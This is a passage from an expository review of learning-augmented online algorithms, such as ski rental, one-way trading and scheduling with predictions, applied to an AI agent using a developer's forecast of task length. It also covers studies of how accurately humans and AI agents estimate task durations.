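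Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, propose ways to choose among such rules. In one, the user sets a weight for each size of error. The agent compares each building point with an ideal plan made with knowledge of the true length but under the same robustness limit, and picks the point whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If all errors count equally and could be of any size, every building point from record 10 onwards ties, and the paper breaks the tie in favour of record 10. Another method uses the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, and the user sets that fraction according to how much risk they will accept.

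### Smoothness and brittleness

A rule is smooth if the loss grows gradually with the forecast error, and brittle if a very small error can cause the worst-case loss. Under Benomar and Perchet's exact definition, a rule is brittle if the highest ratio within any nonzero relative error, however small, equals the rule's robustness. The Purohit rule with λ below 1 is not brittle, but in some problems every rule with an optimal pair of guarantees is brittle.

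*Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved this for one-way trading. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule is better on consistency or robustness without being worse on the other. A trader has one unit of an asset to sell and sees prices one at a time. The trader can sell any fraction at each price and must sell the rest at the last price. The forecast predicts the highest price that will appear.

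Suppose the trader knows that all prices lie between 1 and 4, the forecast is 4, and the trader wants to guarantee at least half the income from selling everything at the highest price, which is a robustness of 2. If the forecast is right, anything sold before the price reaches 4 lowers the income. The most consistent trader therefore sells only enough to keep the guarantee, which is nothing below a price of 2 and about 55% by the time the price nears 4. If the price reaches 4, the trader sells the other 45% and receives 3.35 in all, against a possible 4, a ratio of 1.19. No trader with a robustness of 2 can do better, according to the formula in *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021).

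If the price climbs to 3.99 and then drops to 1, the trader will have sold only the minimum and will earn exactly half of the best possible income. An error of a quarter of one per cent therefore causes as large a loss as the worst forecast could. Selling a little more on the way up would reduce this loss, but it would also lower the income when the forecast is right, and the rule would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

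A similar problem arises for an agent that may be interrupted. In contract scheduling, an agent runs a procedure that gives a result only when it finishes, and longer runs give better results. The agent doesn't know when somebody will ask for the answer. If a user says "I'll be back in an hour", the most consistent plan times the longest run to end at minute 60. If the user returns at minute 59, that run is worthless and the agent has only the result of an earlier, shorter run. A late return does no such harm because the result is ready. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi report that every Pareto-optimal schedule for this problem is brittle.

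The user can also update the forecast. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) gives a method for keeping the schedule Pareto-optimal by extending it each time a run finishes and the forecast moves later.

Line search is the third brittle case. A searcher looks for an object on a straight track without knowing in which direction it lies, and the forecast gives its position. One Pareto-optimal rule, with a consistency of 3 and a robustness of 9, sends the searcher exactly to the predicted position and then back. Benomar and Perchet show that if the object lies just beyond that position, the searcher turns around, explores the other side and comes all the way back before finding it, so the ratio jumps to about 9. If the object lies nearer than predicted, the ratio rises gradually.

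In these three problems, the plan changes at the forecast value itself, and stopping just short of the goal is worth far less than reaching it. A plan with the best possible consistency also has no reserve for a near miss. In the records example, the agent uses the forecast only to tell which side of 10 the task is on, and the tool helps with every later record whether or not the total matches the forecast. Small errors therefore matter only around 10. But they also matter elsewhere if the agent tunes the plan to the exact number, as when it builds the tool at record 12 after a forecast of 11. If the twelfth record is the last, the agent has used 21 units when 10 would have been enough, which is the worst possible outcome for that forecast.

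### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to aim slightly past the forecast. For line search, Benomar and Perchet add a random positive amount to the predicted distance. If this amount averages half the predicted distance, the expected ratio under an exact forecast worsens from 3 to 4, but the ratio still never exceeds 9 on any run. If the object lies 1% further away than predicted, the expected ratio is at most about 4.2 instead of 9.

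Randomness can weaken the guarantees more in other problems. Suppose a seller has one indivisible item, sees offers between 1 and 100 one at a time, and must take the last one after rejecting the others. A known Pareto-optimal rule has a consistency of 5 and a robustness of 20. Under this rule, if the best offer is forecast to be 20 or more, the seller accepts the first offer of at least 20. If the forecast is 20 and the best offer is 19.99, the seller refuses it and may end up with 1. Benomar and Perchet achieve smoothness by lowering the acceptance threshold by a random amount. At one setting, this weakens both guarantees, raising the expected consistency to about 6.4 and the robustness to about 25.

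In this second problem, the brittleness came from the particular rule and can be avoided. Li and colleagues credit a later paper, *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025), with rules that are both smooth and Pareto-optimal. In one-way trading, however, brittleness follows from Pareto-optimality itself.

Other repairs need more information from the person. Elenter and colleagues let the user specify how performance may decline as the error grows, and design the trading rule to follow that profile. Alternatively, the agent can assume that the forecast is within, say, 10% and prepare for the worst case inside that range. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi point out that somebody has to choose the 10% and such rules do poorly when the forecast is very accurate. Li and colleagues redefine consistency as the worst ratio for any error up to a chosen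 size. This definition seems to suit a developer's estimate better, because hardly anyone expects such an estimate to be exact.

### Choosing the size of a solution

So far the agent has decided only when to build one tool at a fixed price. Often it also has to decide how large a solution to build. Suppose storage for the records costs 1 unit per record of capacity, and the agent has to replace all of it if it turns out to be too small. If the agent buys exactly as much as the developer forecasts, an overestimate wastes money, and an underestimate by even one record means buying again.

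Without a forecast, the agent can buy a small amount of storage and, each time the task outgrows it, buy about twice as much. The total cost is never more than four times the lowest cost possible in hindsight.

*A Regression Approach to Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Anand, Ge and colleagues, 2022) combines doubling with a forecast in a rule called Predict-and-Double. The agent chooses a number ε, where a smaller value means more trust in the forecast. It doubles until the best cost for the records seen so far reaches ε/5 of the best cost for the forecast length. It then makes one large purchase, sized for a task that costs 1 + ε/5 times the forecast cost. If the task outgrows that purchase, the agent goes back to doubling.

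If the forecast is right, the early doubling costs at most 4ε/5 times the best cost and the large purchase costs 1 + ε/5 times it, so the consistency is 1 + ε. In the worst case, the task ends immediately after the large purchase. The agent has then spent up to 1 + ε times the forecast cost on a task that needed only ε/5 of it, so the robustness is 5(1 + 1/ε). Anand and colleagues prove that for small ε the robustness of any rule must grow in proportion to 1/ε, but they do not show that 5 is the best multiplier.

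With a forecast of 100 records and ε = 0.5, the agent makes the large purchase at record 10 and buys capacity for 110. The guarantees are 1.5 and 15. The actual costs are these:

| Records that come | Agent's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 136 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 136 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 136 | 1.4 |
| 110 | 136 | 1.2 |
| 111 | 357 | 3.2 |

As the developer's overestimate grows, the ratio climbs steadily until the overestimate is so large that the task ends before the agent has made the large purchase. A small underestimate adds no cost because of the margin, while a larger one makes the ratio jump, though never above 4. Without the margin, the agent would buy capacity for exactly 100 records, and a single extra record would force it to buy capacity for about 200 more. A margin of 10 units prevents this when the developer's estimate is up to 10% too low.

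The right margin also depends on what the human's forecast represents. A developer's most likely figure leaves no room for surprises, so the agent should add a margin. If the figure already includes a buffer, adding another is mostly waste.

The usual measures of forecasting accuracy treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, so a model that scores well on them may still lead to expensive decisions. Anand and colleagues therefore train their forecasting model on a measure that follows the cost curve of Predict-and-Double. By the same reasoning, an agent about to buy storage might do better to ask the developer "how many records could there be?" than "how many do you expect?"

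### Dividing effort among several jobs

An agent may also have several jobs with forecast lengths and want to keep the sum of their finishing times low, for example because a different person is waiting for each. It can do the jobs in order from shortest forecast to longest, or it can ignore the forecasts and divide its time equally among the jobs. Equal sharing keeps the sum to at most twice the lowest possible, however many jobs there are.

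Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar combined the two methods by running them side by side at fixed rates. At a consistency of 1.1, meaning the agent is within 10% of the best sum when the forecasts are right, their method has a robustness of 12. Later work reduced this to 11. The known lower limit was much smaller, and nobody knew whether the robustness or the limit could be improved.

Two papers from October 2026 largely settle the question for deterministic rules. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, find the exact trade-off when there may be any number of jobs. For a robustness R above 2, the best possible consistency is

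c(R) = R × (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2)))

At a consistency of 1.1, this gives a robustness of about 3.6 instead of 11. As the consistency 1 + ε approaches 1, the robustness grows like 1/√ε, compared with 1/ε under the earlier methods.

Their rule assumes the same kind of opponent as in the records example, so every unfinished job might be about to end at any moment. The agent compares the total waiting time so far with the lowest total that would have been possible if all the jobs ended now. As long as the actual total stays within R times the lowest possible one, the agent works only on the job forecast to be shortest. When that would break the limit, it gives the other jobs just enough time to stay within it.

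With ten jobs and R = 3, the agent can't begin by working on one job alone. Suppose it did so for an hour, and all ten jobs were then about to end. Ten people would each have waited an hour, but the other nine jobs could have been finished almost immediately if the agent had done them first. The total waiting time would be about 10 times the minimum possible. If the agent divided the hour equally, the ratio would be about 1.8. The limit of 3 allows it to spend a little over half its time on the job with the shortest forecast and divide the rest among the other nine.

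The rule uses only the predicted order of the jobs. Benomar and Perchet prove that no deterministic rule can get a better trade-off by using the predicted lengths. If this carries over to human forecasts, a developer who can't estimate how long any job will take could help the agent just as much by ranking them. Errors that leave the ranking intact, such as underestimating every job by half, would then not change the agent's plan. A randomized rule can do better if it has the lengths, with an expected robustness of about 2.9 at a consistency of 1.1. Whether randomization also helps when the agent has only the order is an open question.

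The other October paper, *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2026), independently reached the same limit for large numbers of jobs, which makes an error in either proof less likely. It also covers each fixed number of jobs, which matters because an agent may have only a few. Wei and Zhang had already shown that the best possible robustness for two jobs is about 1.6 at a consistency of 1.1. For any number of jobs, Li and colleagues' new rule has a robustness within a factor of 1.5 of the best possible, and at a consistency of 1.1 its robustness never exceeds about 3.9.

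Benomar and Perchet object that under the basic form of this rival rule, the agent goes back to equal sharing as soon as one job's length differs from the forecast, however slightly. Since predicted lengths are never perfect, they argue, the rule would behave like equal sharing in any realistic situation. This is a fair objection to the basic form, and it would apply especially to a developer's round numbers. But Li and colleagues also give a version that tolerates errors up to a chosen size and makes the worst case only slightly worse.

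Both papers assume the agent can switch between jobs without overhead. If an agent has to reload files and rebuild its working context each time, frequent switching could use up much of what the better schedule saves.

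## Combining the forecast with the agent's own evidence

An agent that starts with only the developer's forecast gains its own evidence as it works, because each new record shows that the task has not ended. If the developer forecast 6 records and a seventh arrives, the forecast was too low. The agent can allow for this possibility before it starts.

Suppose the agent believes that a forecast of 6 records is right with probability 0.8. Otherwise 40 records will come, perhaps because the developer sometimes confuses a day's batch with a week's. Building the tool still takes 10 units. The expected cost of a plan is its cost in each case, weighted by the probability of that case:

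| Plan | Cost if 6 come | Cost if 40 come | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never build | 6 | 40 | 12.8 |
| Build at record 7 | 6 | 16 | 8.0 |
| Build at record 10 | 6 | 19 | 8.6 |

Building the tool at record 7 takes the least expected effort of any plan. Doing the first six records by hand takes 6 units, but it gives the agent an 80% chance of never needing the tool, an expected saving of 8 units. The agent follows the developer's forecast while it could still be true and drops it when a seventh record arrives.

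*Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives a similar example. Skis cost 1 a day to rent and 3 to buy, and the season lasts 1 day with probability 0.8 and 5 days with probability 0.2. The best plan is to rent on the first day and buy if there is a second, at an expected cost of 1.6. A skier who knew only the average length of 1.8 days, and treated it as exact, would never buy and spend 1.8 on average.

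### What another record shows

In the 6-or-40 example, the first six records would arrive in either case, so they leave the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. The seventh rules out 6, so the probability of 40 becomes 1. Beliefs about task length are usually more spread out, so they change more gradually.

Suppose instead that the agent gives 6 records a probability of 0.6, and 8 and 40 records 0.2 each. When the seventh record arrives, the agent rules out 6 and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.5 each. Building now would take 10 more units. Doing two more records by hand, and building only if a ninth arrives, would take 2 more units if the total is 8 and 12 more if it is 40, or 7 on average. The agent should therefore recalculate when the seventh record refutes the developer's figure, but keep working by hand unless a ninth arrives.

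A simple test often shows whether the agent should wait before building. Doing one more record by hand takes 1 unit of work and saves 10 if that record is the last, so waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of its being the last is above 10%. If the likely task lengths form a bell curve around the forecast, this chance rises as the task goes on, so the best plan is either to build at once or never to build.

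Long-tailed task lengths have the opposite effect. Suppose the probability of getting at least t records is 1/t, so that half of all tasks have one record but one in a hundred has at least 100. The chance that record t is the last is then 1/(t + 1), which falls to 10% at the ninth record. The longer such a task has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The agent does best by building at record 9 or 10, which is almost the same plan as the break-even rule gives. This plan uses about 3.8 units on average, compared with 10 for building at once.

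### The Bayesian objection to a trust parameter

A Bayesian could object that the agent doesn't need a trust parameter. If it has a probability for each possible length, it can calculate the expected cost of every plan and choose the plan with the lowest. That calculation already determines how far the agent follows the forecast, so a separate λ can't improve the plan and may make it worse. In the 6-or-40 example, under the Purohit rule with λ = 0.5, the agent builds at record 20, at an expected cost of 10.6 units. It would do better to ignore the forecast and build at once.

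Probabilities also let the agent weigh the forecast against other evidence. Suppose the input file is large, and that size is six times as likely with 40 records as with 6. The odds in favour of 6 fall from 4:1 to 4:6, a probability of 0.4. Waiting until record 7 to build now has an expected cost of 12, so the agent should build at once. Any evidence that favours 40 by a factor of more than about 2.7 would change the plan.

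This calculation assumes that the developer had not already seen the file. If the forecast of 6 took the file size into account, the agent would be counting the same evidence twice. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) combines several forecasts by treating each as an independent, noisy reading of the true length. Forecasts from two colleagues who had read the same spreadsheet would not be independent.

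Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, give the objection partial support. They suppose that the agent knows the probability δ that the forecast is wrong, but not what happens if it is. They then assume the worst length for the agent's plan in that case. Under the Purohit rule, the average ratio is at most

(1 − δ)(1 + λ) + δ(1 + 1/λ)

The bound on the average ratio is lowest when λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)), where δ is the probability of error, or when λ = 1 if the square root exceeds 1. A 20% chance of error gives λ = 0.5 and an average ratio of at most 1.8. The agent's estimate of δ therefore determines λ.

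They also show that an agent can do better than put this λ into the old rule. If the forecast is below the price, the agent should build at the break-even point whatever the value of δ. For a forecast of 6 with a 20% chance of error, this reduces the guaranteed average from 1.8 to 1.2. In the 6-or-40 example, the agent would build at record 10, at an expected cost of 8.6 units. This is 0.6 more than under the best plan, but the agent doesn't have to guess the 40.

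Kang and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach with an agent that starts with a probability for every length up to a known maximum. At each record, it rules out the lengths already passed, rescales the remaining probabilities, and builds the tool if that would take no more work than the average remaining handwork. They claim that this minimises the expected work, but it doesn't in the 6-or-40 example. The average handwork at the start is 12.8 units, so the agent builds at once and does 10 units of work, when it could have averaged 8.0 by waiting. The rule compares building now only with never building, not with building later. It is correct for bell-shaped beliefs, where building later is never the best plan.

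Their simulations don't support the claim. With the right probabilities and a price of 100, they report an average ratio of 1.02 over three kinds of distribution. The average can't be that low, because no ratio can be below 1 and their own formula gives 1.11 for one of the three, in which lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 500. The Bayesian objection doesn't depend on this paper, since an agent can compare all the building points, as Kim and Fan do.

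### When the probabilities are wrong

The more serious objection to the Bayesian view is that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. How much this matters depends on which ones are wrong.

An error in the 0.8 does little harm. If the forecast is right with probability q, building at record 7 takes 16 − 10q units on average, which is below 10 whenever q is above 0.6. The agent can therefore choose the right plan without knowing whether the developer is right 70% or 95% of the time. If q is really 0.5, the agent uses 11 units on average instead of 10.

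Changing the longer task's length from 40 records matters more. If it would have fewer than 16 records, the best plan is never to build, which has an expected cost of 7.2 at 12 records. Above 16, building at record 7 is best, and its expected cost stays at 8.0 however long the task might be, even at a million records.

Leaving out the tail of the distribution is dangerous. Suppose the agent believes that either 6 or 12 records will come and plans never to build, but 1,000 arrive. By the thirteenth record, every length it considered has been ruled out. Kang and colleagues' algorithm, as written, then returns "never build", and the agent does all 1,000 by hand. If the agent had moved just 1% of its probability from 12 records to 1,000, it would have built at the thirteenth record, for a total of 22 units.

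A small error in the developer's count of 6 also adds a lot of work. Suppose the count is off by one, so that there are 7 records with probability 0.8 and 40 otherwise. An agent that builds at record 7 always uses 16 units, while one that waits until record 10 uses 9.4 on average.

*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* gives a general method for this kind of delay. The agent finds the best plan for its predicted probabilities, then waits another √b records before building. With b = 10, it waits three more records and builds at record 10 instead of 7. The wait adds 0.6 units on average if the probabilities are exactly right, and it protects the agent when the task runs slightly longer than expected.

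The method also limits the damage from predicted long tails. The agent finds the first point after which its predicted probability of more records is at most 1/√b, or about 32% here. It builds no later than √b records after that point, even if its probabilities favour waiting longer.

The guarantee compares the agent with the best plan it could have made had it known the true probabilities. The additional expected cost grows at most in proportion to √b times the error in the probabilities, where the error is the average number of records by which the agent would have to shift its predicted lengths to match the true ones. An error below 1 counts as 1. However large the error, the additional cost never grows faster than b log b. These bounds describe only growth, so we can infer little from them about the exact cost at a price of 10. The paper also proves that no method can achieve a guarantee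 of this form with a factor that grows more slowly than √b. For any method whose additional cost is only about √b when the probabilities are right, that cost can reach about b log b when they are badly wrong.

An agent that wants a tighter limit on the worst case has to choose a λ again. The paper's second method keeps the expected cost within 1 + 1/λ times that of the best plan, but the worst-case cost can be up to 1 + λ times what the agent could otherwise guarantee. This seems a good answer to the Bayesian objection. Once the agent accepts its probabilities, expected costs determine the plan, but they don't determine how far it should trust those probabilities. A Bayesian can assign further probabilities to the ways the first set might be wrong, but these may be wrong too.

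### Limiting the plan directly

Kim and Fan combine probabilities and λ more simply. Their agent calculates the building point with the lowest expected cost under its predicted probabilities. If that point is outside the range from λb to b/λ, the agent moves it into the range, a step they call a clamp. Whatever the probabilities, the ratio of the agent's expected cost to the expected cost in hindsight is at most 1 + 1/λ − 1/b.

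With λ = 0.5 and a price of 10, the range runs from record 5 to record 20 and the ratio is at most 2.9. In the 6-or-40 example, the agent already plans to build at record 7, so the clamp changes nothing. If the agent instead expects 6 or 12 records and plans never to build, the clamp makes it build at record 20. Its expected cost stays at 7.2 if the belief is right, but if 1,000 records come, it spends 29 units instead of 1,000.

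The clamp works less well when the agent would otherwise build at once. Suppose 6 and 40 records are equally likely. Building at once takes 10 units, but the clamp moves the building point to record 5, so the agent uses 14 units in either case. Building at record 7, which is also within the permitted range, would take an expected 11 units. An agent could avoid this problem by searching the range for the point that takes the fewest expected units. The worst-case limit would still apply, because it holds for every point in the range.

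Kim and Fan's own illustration has the same difficulty. In it, a task lasts either 2b/3 or 2b records with equal probability, and they give building after 2b/3 records as the best plan, with an expected cost of 7b/6. But building at once costs only b. With their setting of λ = 1/3, the clamp would delay building from the start to record b/3, raising the cost to about 4b/3. They give the same figure for the Purohit rule, so the advantage they claim disappears unless the agent searches the range.

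The agent can also choose its building point at random. It gives the lowest-cost points as much probability as a chosen robustness allows, then moves on to higher-cost points until the probabilities add up to 1. In a test with a price of 50 and a robustness of 1.7, tasks lasted 30 days with probability 0.7 and 120 days otherwise. This random version cost 4% more on average than the best plan, compared with about 25% more for two adaptations of the earlier random rule. When lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100, the results were closer, at 16% for this version and 18% and 19% for the adaptations. Information about probabilities helps most when the likely lengths form separate groups, as they do in the 6-or-40 example.

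### Intervals and calibrated probabilities

A developer can give an interval, such as "between 30 and 50 records, with 90% confidence", more easily than a full set of probabilities. Sun and colleagues extend their rules to such forecasts and suggest producing the intervals by conformal prediction. This method uses the errors in past forecasts to make the interval wide enough that it should contain the true value in, say, 90% of new cases. It works for any forecaster, but the new task must come from the same mix of tasks as the past ones.

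In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025) use a single probability v that the task will be long enough to justify the tool. They want v to be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives each of many tasks a 20% chance of passing ten records, about one in five will do so.

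When the calibrated probability v is at most 0.8, the agent builds at the break-even point. When v is higher, it builds after b√((1 − v)/v) units of handwork, or about 3.3 when v is 0.9. The average ratio is at most 1.8 for any v, and at most 1.2 when v is 0.2. In the 6-or-40 example, the agent builds at record 10 and spends 8.6 units on average. Building at record 7 would be better, but the agent can't work that out from v alone, because v doesn't show where below 10 the likely length lies.

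Calibrated probabilities can be more useful than intervals when a task will be either short or long. Suppose a task has 6 records with probability 0.1 and 40 with probability 0.9. A 95% interval has to stretch from 6 to 40, and an agent given only that interval can do no better than build at break-even, spending 17.7 units on average. An agent given the probabilities builds after about three records and spends about 13. This advantage depends on the confidence level, because a 90% interval could contain 40 alone, and the agent would then build just as early.

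Both methods limit the average ratio, which can lead to more work than necessary. If a task has 40 records with probability 0.7 and 6 otherwise, Shen and colleagues' rule still has the agent wait until break-even. That takes 15.1 units of work on average, while building at once would take 10. The rule is this cautious because a short task might have only one record, and building at once would then take ten times the work needed. An agent that knows its short tasks usually have about six records doesn't need that protection.

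The guarantee weakens if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Shen and colleagues use α for the largest gap between a stated probability and the true frequency. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed average ratio at v = 0.2 rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Once α reaches one third, the agent should ignore the stated probability and always build at break-even. Only testing can show whether language-model agents are calibrated well enough to stay within these limits.

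The researchers tested the rule on records from the Citi Bike hire scheme, treating each rider as choosing between paying by the minute and buying a day pass. A small neural network used details such as the start time and place to predict whether a ride would last long enough to justify the pass. The calibrated rule often had the lowest average ratio, ahead of the break-even and interval rules. This is better evidence than a simulation, although the researchers varied the price of the pass themselves and no rider used the advice.

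### Signals during the task

So far the agent has learned about the task's length only from the forecast, evidence available at the start and the arrival of further records. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) adds a signal that is equally likely to arrive at any point between the task's start and end. The signal gives the agent no information beyond its timing. The agent in this paper has no forecast and no probabilities for the task's length.

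A task can provide evidence of its own length. Suppose the records in a batch arrive in random order, and the agent knows that exactly one comes from the company's own office. That record is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch. If it turns up among the first few, the batch is probably short, because in a long batch it would probably have come later.

Suppose building takes as much work as 10 units of handwork. Under one of the paper's simpler rules, the agent never builds if the signal arrives before about 1.2 units of handwork. If the signal arrives between 1.2 and 3.7 units, the agent builds after 10 units. If no signal has arrived by 3.7 units, the agent builds then. On a task of 40 records, the signal comes after 3.7 units about 91% of the time, so the agent usually builds early. On a task of 5 records, the signal comes before 3.7 units about 74% of the time, and the agent finishes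 by hand. The expected ratio is at most 1.49 for every task length. The best possible bound is about 1.48, or 1.44 if the agent also makes random choices. Without a signal, those bounds are 2 and 1.58.

These are averages, and a single run can go badly. On a task of 1,000 records, there is about a 0.1% chance that the signal arrives so early that the agent does the whole task by hand. A rule without the "never build" step has a slightly worse expected ratio of 1.55, but the agent never uses more than 20 units. That rule seems better for a single important job.

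The agent also needs to know how the signal's timing relates to the length. Cardas and colleagues prove that a small departure from equal likelihood makes the guarantee only slightly worse. But a signal that nearly always comes at the end is useless, and many real clues may be like this. If the office's record usually comes last, the agent can infer little from its absence about how many records remain.

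### Learning trust from repeated tasks

The examples so far took the 0.8 as given. An agent that has worked for the same developer before can estimate it from the developer's record. Suppose the developer forecast 6 records for each of ten earlier tasks, and eight of them had 6 records while two had 40. Since the agent knows all ten lengths, it can calculate the total units each plan would have taken. Building at once would have taken 100 units, never building 128, building at record 10 86, and building at record 7 80.

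Regret measures how far the agent fell short of the best of these fixed plans. If it used 95 units while learning, its regret is 15. An agent learns successfully if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks, because its average regret per task then shrinks towards zero.

The comparison has to be with a fixed plan, since even an agent that knows the true probabilities can't match hindsight. With hindsight the ten tasks would have cost 68 units, but the agent couldn't tell at the start of a task whether 6 or 40 records would come. More learning can't close the remaining gap of 1.2 units per task. Kang and colleagues claim that their learning method's regret against hindsight grows only with about the square root of the number of tasks, which can't be true in general. In an example from *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, tasks last b/2 or 2b with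 equal probability. With a price b of 10, the average cost is 10 units under the best plan and 7.5 with hindsight, so the gap grows by an average of 2.5 units with every task.

The method also gives too much weight to early tasks. After each task, the agent shifts a share of its probability to that task's length. With a maximum length of 500, that share is 100% for at least the first six tasks, so one early task of 40 records would make the agent certain that the next will also have 40.

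In Sun and colleagues' more careful approach, the agent learns a separate response for each group of similar forecasts, so what it learns from forecasts of around 6 doesn't affect how it treats forecasts of around 400. This works only if similar forecasts tend to have similar consequences, because otherwise the agent couldn't use earlier tasks to decide how to treat the next forecast.

For the rent-or-buy problem, they prove that regret, measured against a limit on the best policy's expected ratio, grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T tasks, so halving the average regret takes about eight times as many tasks. In their simulations, the learning agent at first did worse than their fixed rule for interval forecasts and overtook it only after many tasks. The fixed rule is designed for the worst case the interval allows, while the agent gradually learns that the actual tasks are less adverse.

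Ten tasks are therefore a short track record. If the developer were right only 60% of the time, at least eight forecasts in ten would still come true about one time in six. At 60%, building at once and building at record 7 do equally well, so a wrong choice near that point loses little. If the true figure is 55%, an agent that builds at record 7 loses half a unit per task.

A single long task gives the agent no such record, because the developer makes only one forecast and the agent can't score it until long after the decision to build. Processing 300 records tests that forecast only once. If the developer has divided the work into twelve folders and forecast each one, the agent can learn something about the remaining forecasts from the first few folders, provided that the folders are alike and the errors don't all have the same cause. For a first task that isn't divided this way, the agent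 has to base its 0.8 on the accuracy of other people's forecasts, or choose a plan whose guarantee doesn't depend on that number.

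## How accurate human forecasts and agents' own estimates are

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a bias that psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested three hypotheses about it and found support for each. People underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. They forecast by imagining how the task will go rather than recalling how long similar tasks took. They also explain past delays in ways that make those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. *Backward planning*, a later article, lists studies that found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

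In one experiment, 37 psychology students forecast how long their theses would take to finish. They expected 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, about 64% longer, according to *planning fallacy*, a summary on the website Changing Minds.

Software estimates can be closer on average. At the company that Grimstad's team followed for two years, estimates of the most likely effort were too low by 11% on average. But overruns and early finishes partly cancel in an average, so it is a poor guide to the error on a single task. An agent deciding whether to build a tool needs to know how often the forecast and the true length fall on opposite sides of the length at which the tool becomes worth building, and the average overrun doesn't show this.

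### Forecasting work done with AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, they forecast how long it would take them with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use the tools.

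The developers expected AI tools to shorten their work by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use the tools. Suppose a developer correctly forecast that a set of tasks would take 10 hours without AI. If that developer had the average expectation and the average result, they would have forecast 7.6 hours with AI and taken 11.9, which is 57% longer than forecast.

The developers' estimate hardly changed after they did the work, and they still believed that the tools had saved 20% of their time. Outside experts made larger errors. Economists forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. So an outsider's forecast isn't necessarily more reliable than the worker's own when the method of working is new, even though people don't usually underestimate how long others will take.

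The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current agents. The developers used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the AI code editor Cursor Pro, which more than half had not used before, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The more lasting finding is that experienced developers got the direction of the effect wrong and didn't notice. They had reported the time they spent on each task, yet they misjudged what those times added up to. To judge how accurate a developer's forecasts have been, an agent should therefore use times recorded for each task rather than the developer's general impression.

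Single forecasts can also be too high. One developer expected to spend an hour, without AI, fixing a library that treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The initial fix took 24 minutes.

### From a developer's hours to an agent's

A job that takes a developer two hours may take an agent a different amount of time, but a batch of 40 records is the same size for both. The planning fallacy also concerns time, so it gives little reason to expect a developer to undercount records.

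Language models give different time estimates for humans and agents. In preliminary work for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how long tasks would take them, another AI agent or a skilled human professional. Over 4,100 sessions, Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. On short tasks, neither model gave itself a shorter estimate than the human, but on long tasks their estimates for themselves were about a tenth as long as those for the human. On tasks that involved operating a desktop, both models gave the human the shorter estimate.

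These are the models' guesses, and nobody timed the humans. If they are roughly right, no single factor converts a developer's hours into an agent's. The two kinds of error can also offset each other. A developer who says "two hours" about a job that would take them three has underestimated their own time, but has still overestimated the agent's if the agent needs twenty minutes. It seems safer for the agent to ask about size in units that don't depend on who does the work, such as records, files or pages, and then work out the time itself, though this helps only if the agent can forecast its own time.

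### How well agents forecast their own running time

The main AgentTime experiments compared agents' time estimates with their actual times on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering exam questions, coding, computer use and automated research. Each of three agents read a task description and estimated how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, the same agent did the task with no time limit, and a timer outside its working environment recorded how long it took.

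| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median running time | Average forecast ÷ running time | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 6 minutes | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 13 minutes | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes. The averages in the table are geometric means, so a forecast of twice the running time counts as equally wrong as a forecast of half the running time. The typical miss doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so a miss of 2.6 times on a ten-minute task means a forecast of either about 26 minutes or about 4 minutes.

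The agents' forecasts are mostly too long, so scaling them down could help. It could help Sol considerably, since its forecasts are about three times too long on average, but it would help Fable and Astra much less. Dividing all of Fable's forecasts by 1.3 removes the average bias, but they would still typically be off by a factor of at least about 2, because some are too long and others too short. The same holds for Astra.

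Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether the forecasts follow the length of the task. An agent that always answers "15 minutes" may look accurate if its tasks happen to average 15 minutes, although its forecasts can't tell a short task from a long one. The researchers fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β log(running time)

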